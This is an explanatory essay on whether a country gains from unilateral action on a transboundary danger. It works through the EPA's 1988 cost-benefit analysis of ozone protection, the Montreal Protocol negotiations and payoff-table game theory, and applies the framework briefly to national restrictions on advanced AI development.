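# Whether a leading state gains by acting alone: cost-benefit calculations for ozone protection and for AI

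## What it means for a country to gain from acting alone

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), estimated that cutting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer would bring Americans $1,373 billion in benefits for $21 billion in costs, even if no other country made the same cuts. This is unusual, because a country that restrains its own industry to reduce a shared danger usually bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads across the world and industries elsewhere carry on as before. Governments therefore tend to wait for a treaty. If the United States or China, whose developers build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models or come close to it, restricted those models or spent heavily on making them safer, and no other state did the same, would the benefits to its own people exceed the costs?

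The EPA's procedure applies to any danger that crosses borders, although we cannot settle any question about AI from the ozone figures themselves. The ozone case is a good place to learn the parts of the procedure because the chemistry and the treaty are both fairly simple.

### The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 9 to 22 miles above the ground according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery* (2025), where it shields people from the sun's ultraviolet light. When the ozone layer thins, more of that light reaches the surface. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the results.

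Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the main cause of ozone depletion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that manufacturers first put them in refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. Industry later used them in air conditioners and, above all, in aerosol spray cans, and also to blow foam and sterilise hospital equipment. Halons, a related family of chemicals, put out fires. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine atoms there, which destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so emissions from one generation's spray cans can harm several later generations. A tonne of CFC does the same damage whichever country releases it.

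On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed a treaty to limit these chemicals. The original text (HMSO, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990) required each member to cap its yearly consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, at 80 percent of that level from July 1993, and at 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay these limits by ten years. Members also had to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside the treaty.

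Governments soon went further, agreeing in 1990 to phase out several CFCs altogether. Every country has since ratified the treaty. If current policies stay in place, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The Antarctic ozone hole still varies widely from year to year. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in ten years but did not change the long-term trend, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

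### Counting gains and losses at home

A domestic cost-benefit analysis counts a policy's costs and benefits only for the country's own residents. Suppose a rule costs Americans $10 billion and prevents $15 billion of harm in the United States and $40 billion of harm abroad. The net gain is $5 billion in a domestic analysis and $45 billion in a global one. A policy can therefore fail a domestic analysis and still do a great deal of good worldwide. The EPA's figures are domestic, since the agency counted skin cancers and cataracts only in the United States.

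Timing also makes the comparison difficult, because the costs of ozone protection fell on industry at once, while the EPA expected the benefits to build up over hundreds of years. Economists compare such sums by converting each one to its present value, which is what a future gain or loss is worth today. A sum X due in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the analyst marks down future gains and losses. At the 2 percent rate the EPA used, $102 due next year is worth $100 today. The choice of rate matters little over a year or two but a great deal over a lifetime. A sum of $100 due in 50 years is worth about $37 today at 2 percent and about $5 at 6 percent.

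To include deaths in a cost-benefit calculation, officials put a money value on preventing them, based on what people will pay for small cuts in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $30 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $3 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is then $3 million, which is the EPA's 1988 figure. This method values small risks spread over many people and does not assume that anyone would accept $3 million in exchange for certain death.

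### The unilateral test

Once every gain and loss is in present value, the question whether a country gains by acting alone comes down to whether this expression is greater than zero:

a × B − K

B is the benefit the country would get if all countries adopted the policy, and K is the country's own cost of adopting it. The share removed alone, a, is the fraction of B that the country gets if it alone adopts the policy. All benefits and costs are measured against a world in which no country acts. A policy passes the unilateral test when a × B exceeds K.

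If B is $100 billion, K is $20 billion and a is 0.3, the country gains $10 billion by acting alone. If a is 0.1 instead, it loses $10 billion by acting alone, though it would still gain $80 billion if everyone acted. The country gains by acting alone when a > K / B, so how precisely an analyst needs to estimate a depends on the ratio of the cost to the joint benefit. If the cost is 1 percent of the joint benefit, the country needs to remove only a little over 1 percent of the danger by itself, and a rough estimate of a is often enough. If the cost is half the joint benefit, the country needs to remove more than half the danger, and most of the argument will be about the value of a.

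The value of a can differ from the country's share of the world's pollution. Harm may rise faster than emissions do, so that the first cuts prevent more harm than the last. A country acting alone may also delay a harm it cannot prevent, and the delay is itself valuable, particularly at a high discount rate. Acting alone can also cause leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries that do not restrict it. If one country stops making 100 tonnes of a chemical and factories elsewhere add 30 tonnes in response, world production falls by only 70. Sunstein notes that a badly designed ozone treaty might have just moved production from rich countries to poor ones. If other countries respond strongly enough, a falls below zero and acting alone makes the danger worse.

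The cost K can also depend on what other countries do. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, warned that if the treaty left many countries out, manufacturers there would take over the production its members gave up. American producers were also more eager to develop substitutes when they could expect a world market for them. The EPA nonetheless used the same cost, $21 billion, whether or not other countries took part. If acting alone and acting with others cost different amounts, the unilateral test should use the cost of acting alone.

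For an AI policy, B would be the harm a country's residents avoid when every state with advanced developers adopts the policy, weighted by the probability of that harm. K would include any commercial and military advantage the country gives up. The value of a would depend on how much of the danger to those residents comes from the country's own developers, and on what foreign developers do when the domestic ones slow down.

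### When others' choices matter

The unilateral test covers only the case where nobody else acts. A government also has to know what it would do if others did act, and the kind of problem it faces depends on what it would do in each case.

Imagine two identical countries that each get a benefit, B, of 10 if both act. If only one acts, both get 10 × a, because neither can keep the benefit to itself. Each country that acts pays K. The tables below show the net gain to one country, and the other's gains follow the same pattern. In the first table, a is 0.5 and K is only 2.

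| Acting alone pays (a = 0.5, K = 2) | The other acts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This country acts | 8 | 3 |
| This country holds back | 5 | 0 |

Each country does better by acting, whether the other acts (8 rather than 5) or not (3 rather than 0), so neither needs a promise from the other before it moves. Each still has good reason to want one, because the other's participation raises its gain from 3 to 8. A country that gains by acting alone may therefore be among those that most want a treaty, or even the one that wants it most.

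Now raise the cost to 7 and leave everything else as it was.

| Prisoner's dilemma (a = 0.5, K = 7) | The other acts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This country acts | 3 | −2 |
| This country holds back | 5 | 0 |

Holding back is now better in both columns, so both countries hold back and get nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had acted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. A bare promise to act does not help, because each country still gains by breaking it. The treaty has to change the payoffs, for example by penalising any country that holds back.

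In the last table the cost stays at 7, but a falls to 0.1, so one country's effort achieves very little unless the other joins in.

| Coordination problem (a = 0.1, K = 7) | The other acts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This country acts | 3 | −6 |
| This country holds back | 1 | 0 |

Here the best choice is to do whatever the other country does. If both act, neither wants to stop, since stopping would cut its gain from 3 to 1, and if both hold back, neither wants to start. The obstacle is trust, because a country that acts in the false belief that the other will follow loses 6. A country acting alone also loses in the prisoner's dilemma, but there is a large practical difference, because here two governments that could reliably observe each other might need no penalties.

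A country gains by acting alone when a × B exceeds K, and gains by joining a country that already acts when (1 − a) × B exceeds K. Acting is the best choice whatever the other country does only if both conditions hold. When a is above one half, the first can hold while the second fails. For example, if B is 10, a is 0.8 and K is 5, a country gains 3 by acting alone, 5 by joining the other and 8 by leaving the work to the other. Each country would then act if the other did not, but would much prefer that the other act alone.

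### Montreal and Kyoto

In a 1999 essay the economist Scott Barrett compared the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Sunstein, who drew on a later book of Barrett's and reached much the same conclusions, used domestic costs and benefits to explain why the United States championed Montreal and rejected Kyoto. For ozone he used the EPA's estimates, in which B was $3,575 billion and a was about 0.38, so the benefits of acting alone were many times the cost. For Kyoto he used work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which suggested that the United States would gain about $12 billion if all parties complied and roughly nothing if it complied alone, at a cost of $325 billion. Because K was greater than B, Kyoto was a net loss for the United States whatever the value of a. On these numbers neither treaty was a prisoner's dilemma for the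 United States.

Sunstein presents the numbers as a record of how the two treaties looked to influential people at the time, without vouching for them. How far such calculations decided US policy is disputed. The Kyoto cost also needs correcting for a unilateral test, because the $325 billion assumes that industrialised countries could trade emission permits with each other, and a United States complying alone would have had nobody to trade with. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate without effective trading was $852 billion, so acting alone probably looked even worse than Sunstein's table suggests.

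Sunstein's comparison also shows that a payoff table describes a particular policy for a particular state. He thinks that climate change may well be a prisoner's dilemma, and that a better-designed treaty than Kyoto could be in the world's interest. On ozone, he finds it plausible that many governments would make large cuts only if they expected others to do so. Those governments would then have faced a coordination problem, while the United States had reason to go ahead regardless. Developing countries saw too little gain in cutting even if others did. They joined a treaty that gave them ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund that began with $400 million.

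## How the US Environmental Protection Agency costed ozone protection by one country

Executive Order 12291 required US agencies to compare the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The order covered the limits on CFCs and halons that the EPA proposed in the Federal Register (1987) to carry out the Montreal Protocol. The agency's analysts examined eight cases. One had no controls, six had most of the world adopting limits of varying strictness, and one had the United States following the Montreal timetable alone. They included this last case "for comparison purposes only", since the treaty already existed.

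For every case, the analysts projected how much of the chemicals the world would use and estimated the resulting ozone loss, illness and death. They then put a money value on the harm avoided and compared it with the cost of using less CFC and halon.

### Chemical use and ozone loss

The EPA first estimated how much CFC and halon the world would use if no government restricted them. It divided the world into six regions, started from use in 1986 and tied future growth in use to economic growth, which CFC use had generally outpaced. For the main CFCs, it assumed that US use would grow by 3.75 percent a year until 1992 and by 2.5 percent a year from then until 2050. For China and India, it assumed growth of 15 percent a year at first and 10 percent for the rest of the century. It held use constant everywhere after 2050. On these assumptions, world use, weighted by each chemical's power to destroy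 ozone, would rise from about 1 billion kilograms in 1986 to more than 7 billion in 2050.

The agency called projections this long speculative. An earlier draft had assumed 2.5 percent growth from the start. US production of the two main CFCs then grew by 11 and 14 percent in a single year, so the analysts raised the rate for the early years.

Next, the analysts fed the resulting emissions into a simplified version of an atmospheric model. Emissions lag behind use, because rigid foam and refrigerators hold their CFCs for years. The data behind the simplified model did not support estimates beyond a 50 percent loss of ozone, so they capped the loss there. In the projection without controls, the ozone layer lost 4.6 percent by 2025, 15.7 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2075. The loss sped up as chlorine accumulated, and it continued after 2050 even though use had stopped growing.

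The agency's analysts left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their model because nobody could yet explain it well enough to model it. They also left out a March 1988 report on ozone trends, which appeared too late to use. Early measurements suggested that ozone was thinning faster than the models predicted. The agency was therefore more likely to have understated the danger from the chemistry than to have overstated it.

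### Illness and deaths

To convert the extra ultraviolet light into extra skin cancers, the EPA used this equation:

extra incidence = (1 + extra exposure)^b − 1

Both "extra" terms are fractions of the original level, and b measures how strongly a disease responds to exposure. For squamous cell carcinoma, one of the two common skin cancers, b was about 2 in white men, so 10 percent more ultraviolet light would cause about 21 percent more cases. For melanoma, which is rarer and much more dangerous, b was between 0.3 and 0.6 in the agency's data, so the same increase in light would cause about 3 to 6 percent more cases.

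Analysts applied these equations to the white population of three regions of the country, by age and sex, and assumed that skin cancer rates in other Americans would not change. They also assumed that 3.75 percent of squamous cell cancers and 0.31 percent of basal cell cancers, the other common kind, were fatal, and they estimated melanoma deaths separately. Their cataract estimates covered the whole population.

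Without controls, ultraviolet light at the ground would have been 157 percent stronger in 2075. Americans born before that year would have had 178 million more cases of the two most common skin cancers, in addition to the about 160 million the agency expected among them with no ozone loss, so the total would have more than doubled. The table shows the main results for the three scenarios that matter here.

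| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss in 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss in 2075 | 50% (cap) | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss in 2100 | 50% (cap) | 49.0% | 1.2% |
| Extra skin cancer deaths, Americans born before 2075 | 3.74 million | 2.53 million | 0.09 million |
| Deaths avoided | – | 1.21 million | 3.65 million |
| Extra cataracts, same people | 20.0 million | 15.8 million | 0.9 million |
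| Benefits (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 to 40 | 21 to 40 |

### The value of the harm avoided

The EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million and raised that value by an average of 1.7 percent a year until 2075, because it assumed that people would pay more for safety as their incomes grew. This increase nearly cancels out the EPA's 2 percent discount rate. A death prevented in 2075 counts for about $2.3 million in present value, compared with about $0.5 million if the value had stayed at $3 million.

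The agency valued non-fatal illness at the cost of treatment and lost work, which a panel of skin cancer specialists put at $4,000 to $15,000 a case, depending on the type of cancer. It valued a cataract at $15,000. The estimates for crops and fish were much rougher. Analysts applied the response of soybeans in field trials to all the major grains, and the response of anchovy larvae to every commercial fish and shellfish.

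| Source of benefit (billions of 1985 dollars) | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from common skin cancers | 1,250 | 3,216 |
| Deaths from melanoma | 74 | 224 |
| Treatment and lost work from skin cancers | 28 | 74 |
| Cataracts | 1 | 3 |
| Crops, fish, plastics and ports | 20 | 58 |
| Total | 1,373 | 3,575 |

Avoided deaths make up 96 percent of the benefit of acting alone, so the crude treatment of crops and fish hardly affects the total. The other benefits come to $49 billion. Even with no money value placed on life, acting alone would have easily covered its cost at the agency's lower estimate of $21 billion, and narrowly covered it at the higher estimate of about $40 billion.

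### What using less CFC would cost

Estimating the costs was mostly engineering work. The EPA divided the uses of CFCs and halons into 74 applications and listed nearly 900 ways to use less of them. For example, a garage could capture and reuse the refrigerant from a car's air conditioner, and a maker of foam packaging could switch to a less damaging gas. The analysts rejected about 350 options as too dangerous, impractical or expensive. They then removed others that overlapped or that firms were unlikely to choose, which left about 300.

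For each option for reducing CFC use, the EPA worked out a trigger price, the rise in the price of CFCs at which a firm would save money by adopting the option. It then added up the reductions in order of trigger price until they met the cut the rule required. The trigger price of the last option needed was the expected rise in the market price. If industry responded slowly, CFC prices would rise by $6.69 per kilogram in 1989, to more than four times their previous level. From 1998 the rise would settle at $5.48, the cost of replacing CFCs in car air conditioners.

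The agency counted as costs only the additional labour, equipment, energy and materials that the economy would use up. This excluded most of that early price rise. When CFCs become scarce, buyers pay producers more for the ones that remain. Economists call this a transfer, because one group loses what another gains. In the slow case, the costs came to $47 million in 1989, while transfers came to about $2 billion. Consumers could thus have felt a much larger burden than the one in the cost-benefit table.

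The cost range of $21 billion to $40 billion reflects two assumptions about how industry would behave. The upper figure applies if firms start late, adopt new methods slowly and save relatively little CFC, and the lower figure applies if they move quickly. The agency used the lower figure in its main comparison. This was the more optimistic choice, but the agency said the slow case was not necessarily more likely. Using the upper figure would nearly double the cost but barely change the result, because the costs and benefits were so far apart.

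### Working the unilateral test

The share removed by acting alone, a, is 1,373 / 3,575, or about 0.38. The share needed to cover the cost is 21 / 3,575, or about 0.006, and about 0.011 at the higher cost. Even at the higher cost, an analyst could have overestimated a by a factor of thirty and still correctly concluded that acting alone was worth the cost.

The 0.38 share is measured in money, and other measures give different results. Acting alone would have prevented 33 percent as many deaths as the treaty among people born before 2075. The money share is higher because the deaths prevented by acting alone come earlier on average, so discounting reduces their value less. The United States alone would have achieved 47 percent of the treaty's effect on ozone in 2075, but only 2 percent in 2100.

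The collapse between 2075 and 2100 happens because acting alone mostly delayed ozone loss. Use in the rest of the world kept growing as before, so loss in the US-only case reached 49 percent by 2100, compared with 50 percent with no controls, where the estimate was capped. People born after 2075 would have gained little. The agency's tables imply benefits to them of $53 billion from the United States acting alone and $680 billion from the treaty, so a is only about 0.08 for this group. Even so, $53 billion is well above the cost of continuing the controls from 2075 to 2165, about $13 billion in the slow-industry case.

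Part of this collapse comes from the model's 50 percent cap on ozone loss. Without controls, the true loss in 2100 would have exceeded 50 percent, but the analysts could not say by how much. If it had reached 70 percent, for instance, the United States acting alone would have saved 21 points of ozone in 2100 instead of 1. The cap therefore understates how much acting alone would have helped later generations.

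The delay gained by acting alone would have prevented about 21,300 skin cancer deaths among Americans already alive in the 1980s. Nearly all of those deaths would have come before 2075. Using the agency's values, preventing them was therefore worth between $49 billion and $64 billion, more than the whole cost of the controls through 2075. A voter who cared only about Americans then living could have supported the policy on those grounds.

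### Changing the discount rate and the value of life

The EPA reran its calculation with different assumptions about growth in CFC use, foreign participation, other gases in the atmosphere, cancer rates and medical progress. The discount rate affected the result most. With a rate of 6 percent instead of 2 percent, the value of the deaths avoided under the Montreal Protocol was still about 12 times the cost.

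The estimates for the United States acting alone varied widely with the discount rate and the value assigned to a life. With a discount rate of 6 percent and a value of $2 million per life, the benefits were $19 billion and the costs $5 billion. With a rate of 1 percent and a value of $12 million, the benefits were $16,876 billion and the costs $35 billion. Benefits exceeded costs in both cases, although the benefits were nearly 900 times larger in the second. Costs varied much less because so many of them come in the first few decades.

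Neither run used the rate that the government normally required. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviewed major rules for the White House, had told agencies since 1972 to use 10 percent after inflation. The EPA listed alternatives of 0, 1 and 6 percent beside its 2 percent figures. Moving from 6 to 10 percent removes 84 percent of the present value of a benefit 50 years away and about 98 percent of one a century away. It would have reduced the $19 billion of benefits to about $3 billion if they came 50 years out on average, or about $1.4 billion if they came 70 years out. The $5 billion of costs would also have shrunk, but proportionally less. At the official rate, the case for acting alone would have been close and might have failed.

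The United States would therefore have gained by acting alone if its government cared about deaths several decades away nearly as much as about deaths today. The conclusion that it would have gained on any reasonable assumptions is a little too strong. Sunstein accepts in a footnote that the low discount rate suggests some altruism towards future generations, but adds that these were future generations of Americans, so the calculation remained one of national interest.

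### What other countries and ordinary people would have done

In the US-only case, the EPA assumed that CFC use in every other country would grow exactly as if the United States had done nothing. In the treaty case, it assumed that CFC use would grow more slowly even in countries that did not join, at three-eighths of the normal rate in developed countries and half in developing ones. It expected "technological rechanneling", meaning that once governments plan to restrict a chemical, firms stop designing new products around it and research alternatives instead. Countries outside the treaty would then adopt some of these alternatives too, partly because they wanted to sell goods to countries inside it.

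This difference in treatment makes acting alone look worse relative to the treaty. The United States was one of the largest markets for CFC products, and American firms would also have developed substitutes under a purely domestic rule. Some foreign firms would probably have copied them, in which case the true value of a was higher than 0.38.

In the US-only case, the agency assumed no leakage, meaning that foreign producers would not replace any of the emissions the United States cut. Leakage would have reduced the benefits of acting alone. If benefits fall in proportion to the net reduction in emissions, foreign producers would have had to replace about 98 percent of the American cut before the costs exceeded the benefits. At the higher cost estimate, the figure is 97 percent.

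A more serious weakness is the assumption that people would not change their behaviour. The agency measured exposure by the amount of ultraviolet light reaching the ground, which matches exposure on the skin only if people spend as much time outdoors, in the same clothes, as before. Americans would very likely have sunbathed less as the light became more than twice as strong and skin cancer rates doubled. Hats, sunscreen and staying indoors would have prevented many of the deaths, although these precautions also have costs. Even if precautions and better medicine had removed nine-tenths of all the benefits, the remaining benefits of acting alone would have been $137 billion, more than six times the agency's main cost estimate.

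Governments would presumably have reacted too. In the case with no controls, no country ever restricts CFCs, even after half the ozone layer has gone. A government deciding in 1988 was choosing between acting then and acting some years later, when the damage would have been more obvious. Acting early avoids the harm done during the wait and the harm from long-lived chemicals released in the meantime. This benefit is smaller than the benefit of acting compared with never acting, and none of the eight cases measures it. Most of the agency's $1,373 billion comes from deaths among people not yet born, some of which later governments would have had time to prevent. This objection seems stronger than the one about leakage, and it also applies to the treaty figures.

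The agency also listed costs that it had not estimated in dollars. They included temporary layoffs while factories installed new equipment, the cost of administering the rule, and any unknown hazards from the chemicals that would replace CFCs. Its longer list of omitted benefits included preventing skin cancer patients' pain and suffering, damage to the immune system, the effect of additional smog on people's lungs, and most of the harm to forests and sea life. The net effect of these omissions is unknown, but the omitted costs would have had to exceed the omitted benefits by more than $1,300 billion to change the result.

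### Later estimates of the costs and the harm

Some critics thought the EPA had badly underestimated the cost of the controls. *The High Cost of Cool* (Lieberman 1994), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, put the cost at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for refrigeration and air conditioning alone. By then governments had agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by the end of 1995, so this estimate covered a faster and much deeper cut than the EPA's 1988 estimate did.

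The largest item was car air conditioning, at $28 billion to $42 billion. Lieberman assumed that 140 million vehicles would each need two more services before their owners scrapped them, and each service would cost $100 to $150 more than before. Part of that increase came from the price of the refrigerant, which had risen from under $1 a pound to between $8 and $10 because of production limits and taxes. Motorists paid the higher price, but much of the rise was therefore a transfer to producers or the government, which the agency's method would leave out.

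Lieberman's other large cost was energy, which he put at between zero and $32.1 billion. For the upper figure, he assumed that equipment without CFCs would use more electricity than comparable equipment with them. Studies by the EPA and the Department of Energy had found little or no difference, but Lieberman objected that they compared new machines with old, inefficient ones. He accepted that the true difference was hard to measure because nobody was building advanced CFC equipment any longer.

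Taken at face value, $99.4 billion is about 7 percent of the benefit the agency expected from acting alone. The share needed to break even rises from 0.006 to about 0.03, still far below 0.38. But his lower figure would exceed the $19 billion of benefits in the run with a 6 percent discount rate and $2 million per life. The benefits of acting alone therefore exceed its costs under either the high cost estimate or the high discount rate, but might not under both. The comparison is slightly unfair to the policy, because a complete phase-out would also have saved more ozone than the half cut that produced the $19 billion.

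Later official estimates were closer to the original. In a 1999 report to Congress on the Clean Air Act, the agency put the cost of the full US programme to protect the ozone layer at $27 billion and the benefits at $530 billion, using a 5 percent discount rate. The higher rate explains some of the difference from 1988 in both costs and benefits. These figures were again the regulator's projections, not records of what firms actually spent.

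In 2020 the agency published new modelling of health effects, estimating that the Montreal Protocol and all its later amendments would prevent about 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The estimate of deaths prevented is more than a third below the 3.65 million in the 1988 analysis, even though it covers more people and a stricter treaty. The estimate of cataracts prevented is more than three times the 1988 figure. If we reduce the 1988 benefit of acting alone in proportion to the fall in deaths prevented, about $865 billion remains, roughly 40 times the cost.

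## Whether the cost-benefit figures decided US ozone policy

The EPA's figure for acting alone cannot have persuaded the US government to protect the ozone layer, because President Ronald Reagan settled the American negotiating position in June 1987, more than a year before the agency published its final analysis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1978 | The EPA bans CFCs in non-essential aerosol sprays |
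| November 1986 | The State Department sets its negotiating aims: a freeze, then cuts of up to 95 percent |
| 15 May 1987 | The Council of Economic Advisers estimates the costs and benefits of a treaty |
| 20 May 1987 | Cabinet officials discuss the treaty and fail to agree |
| 18 June 1987 | Reagan hears both sides |
| 25 June 1987 | Reagan issues instructions to the negotiators |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
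| December 1987 | The EPA proposes a domestic rule, with a draft analysis |
| August 1988 | The EPA issues the rule, with its final analysis |

The August 1988 rule copied the treaty's terms, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The agency's final analysis was also soon out of date, because it had estimated the cost of a 50% cut, and in September the agency's head, Lee Thomas, called for a complete phase-out, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

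The aerosol ban of 1978 is the clearest case of the United States acting alone on ozone. Officials had little evidence for it. The sociologist Grundmann (2012) points out in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* that nobody had yet found lower ozone levels, stronger ultraviolet light or any actual harm. But the ban cost little. Sunstein recounts that worried American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. US aerosol production then fell by nearly 95 percent. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned.

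### The Council of Economic Advisers' study

A different study did reach the White House in time. Moore, one of the three members of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, sent the study's results in *Ozone Background Paper* (1987) to the staff of the Domestic Policy Council, the cabinet committee reviewing the American position.

Moore started from the EPA's existing estimates of skin cancer deaths. A freeze on CFCs followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075. He valued preventing these deaths at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. A further 30 percent cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths, worth $106 billion. Moore thought this cut was also justified, though its ratio was much smaller, and he noted that it would follow a further review of the science and economics.

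These benefits work out at about $1.34 million per death prevented in present value, although most of those deaths would have occurred decades later. The Council must therefore have used a discount rate well below the official 10 percent, at which preventing a death in 50 years would have counted for less than 1 percent of its undiscounted value. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, explains that officials adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, after which any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. The Reagan Library lists DeCanio's ozone files among those of the Council's staff economists, so he knew the reasoning at first hand but was also judging work close to his own. The Council's figures, like the EPA's, therefore depended on how much weight officials gave to Americans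 not yet born.

Moore's estimate of $1,328 billion was for an international treaty. Its closeness to the EPA's later figure of $1,373 billion for the United States alone is a coincidence. Officials preparing for the cabinet committee's meeting on 20 May wrote that acting alone "would not be effective in protecting the ozone layer", because the United States accounted for only 27 percent of world CFC use (Reagan Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987).

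By Moore's figures, acting alone would have been worth the cost if the United States could have secured just 1 percent of the joint benefit by itself. If it had secured 27 percent, in line with its share of use, the benefits would have been about $360 billion. The cabinet had almost all the information it needed to make this comparison before the treaty existed, but its advisers dismissed acting alone as ineffective and did not work out whether it was worth the cost.

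One objection was that Americans would have protected themselves from stronger sunlight. A brief reply, also in the files of the Council's chairman, Beryl Sprinkel, was that such precautions could be very costly, because people value being able to go outside freely. The Council did not put a figure on the loss of that freedom, so we cannot tell how much of the $1,328 billion it would replace.

### Reagan's decision

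Sunstein cites the Council's study as evidence that perceived domestic gains drove US policy, and says it resolved the disagreement within the administration. The State Department and the EPA wanted a strong treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition, with support from the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the Office of Management and Budget and some White House staff, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified papers. Hodel's allies questioned the science and warned of damage to the economy. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later called the study a "major break" that dismayed these opponents and swayed some officials who had stayed out of the dispute.

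The economists' change of mind is probably the best evidence for Sunstein's view. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), talking points for the meeting with Reagan on 18 June, they described themselves as initially sceptical and complained that environmentalists had too often cried wolf. Most other departments took the side their usual responsibilities would suggest, but the economists came to support a regulation they had been inclined to oppose. Presenting themselves as converts was also a good way to persuade Reagan, so they may have exaggerated their earlier doubts.

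However, the ratio of 100 to 1 applied to the freeze, which all the agencies accepted. They disagreed most sharply about the extra 30 percent cut. Moore gave no ratio for that cut and relied partly on the promise of a later review. Reagan chose the extra cut even though the Domestic Policy Council had also been cautious, advising him in its options memo that further reductions were indicated "in a majority of cases", depending on information yet to come.

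State Department officials had other arguments for a strong treaty. In late May, Assistant Secretary of State Negroponte asked Secretary of State George Shultz to defend the American position and to take the matter to Reagan if necessary (*Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese*, 1987). In June, Benedick drafted talking points saying that the United States would lose international credibility and face a political backlash at home if it retreated (*Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). The backlash was a realistic threat, since the Senate voted 80 to 2 that year for an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, a prompt automatic cut of at least half, and their eventual near-elimination.

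Nobody knows exactly why Reagan decided as he did. He wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers, but by 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. In his instructions, issued the next day, he described the treaty as of great importance (White House, 1987). *Memo Review of President Reagan's memo to Domestic Policy Council Members, 06/25/1987* (El Jawhari, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) notes that he gave neither a rationale nor data for the cuts.

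Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. Shultz later suggested that Reagan's skin cancer surgery and love of riding outdoors had helped him see what was at stake, while Lee Thomas recalled that Reagan was especially supportive once it was clear that business was too, according to TIME. The National Security Archive infers that the economists' study must have played a major role, but also notes that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives that month.

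The State Department had set out its aims six months before Moore's memo, so the study cannot have created the policy, but it plausibly helped to stop the cabinet from abandoning it. If the economists had found that costs exceeded benefits, Hodel's side would have had a much stronger case to take to a president who disliked regulation. The figures may therefore have been necessary for the outcome without being its main cause.

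### Objections to Sunstein's explanation

Sunstein thinks something like an informal version of the analysis influenced people outside the executive branch, who could see that skin cancer was frightening and that controls would cost them little. He does not claim that officials always follow formal calculations. His weaker claim is easier to believe but much harder to test, because we could redescribe almost any motive as an informal judgement about gains and losses.

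Grundmann argues that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive role. In his account, a coalition of atmospheric scientists, government agencies, UNEP and the State Department pushed the treaty through against White House resistance. He relies heavily on Benedick's history, which is also the main source for the claim that the economists' study was important, so much of the disagreement is about how to weigh the same events. The chronology supports Grundmann on who started the policy, but he does not address the study's effect on wavering officials.

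In *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Jonathan Adler makes the more general objection that national totals often fail to predict national policy, because small groups with a lot to gain or lose lobby harder than the many people who each have a little at stake. Trade policy, for example, includes many measures that cost a country more than they bring in. Adler was writing about climate change, and his argument is difficult to test on ozone because by 1987 the main American producers supported international limits, which the national totals also favored. If the producers had fought the treaty and lost, that would have been much better evidence that the totals mattered.

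In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Magraw, a former government official, doubts that governments reason as a single actor. He describes agencies with different mandates, values and legal duties bargaining until they reach a position. According to people who were present, one of Magraw's staff asked President George W. Bush why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, and Bush replied that it would not be cool. Magraw's experience was of climate policy in the 1990s and after, but his description of bargaining between agencies fits the ozone dispute well. Figures can still have some influence on such bargaining, since an estimate can help one agency win an argument with another.

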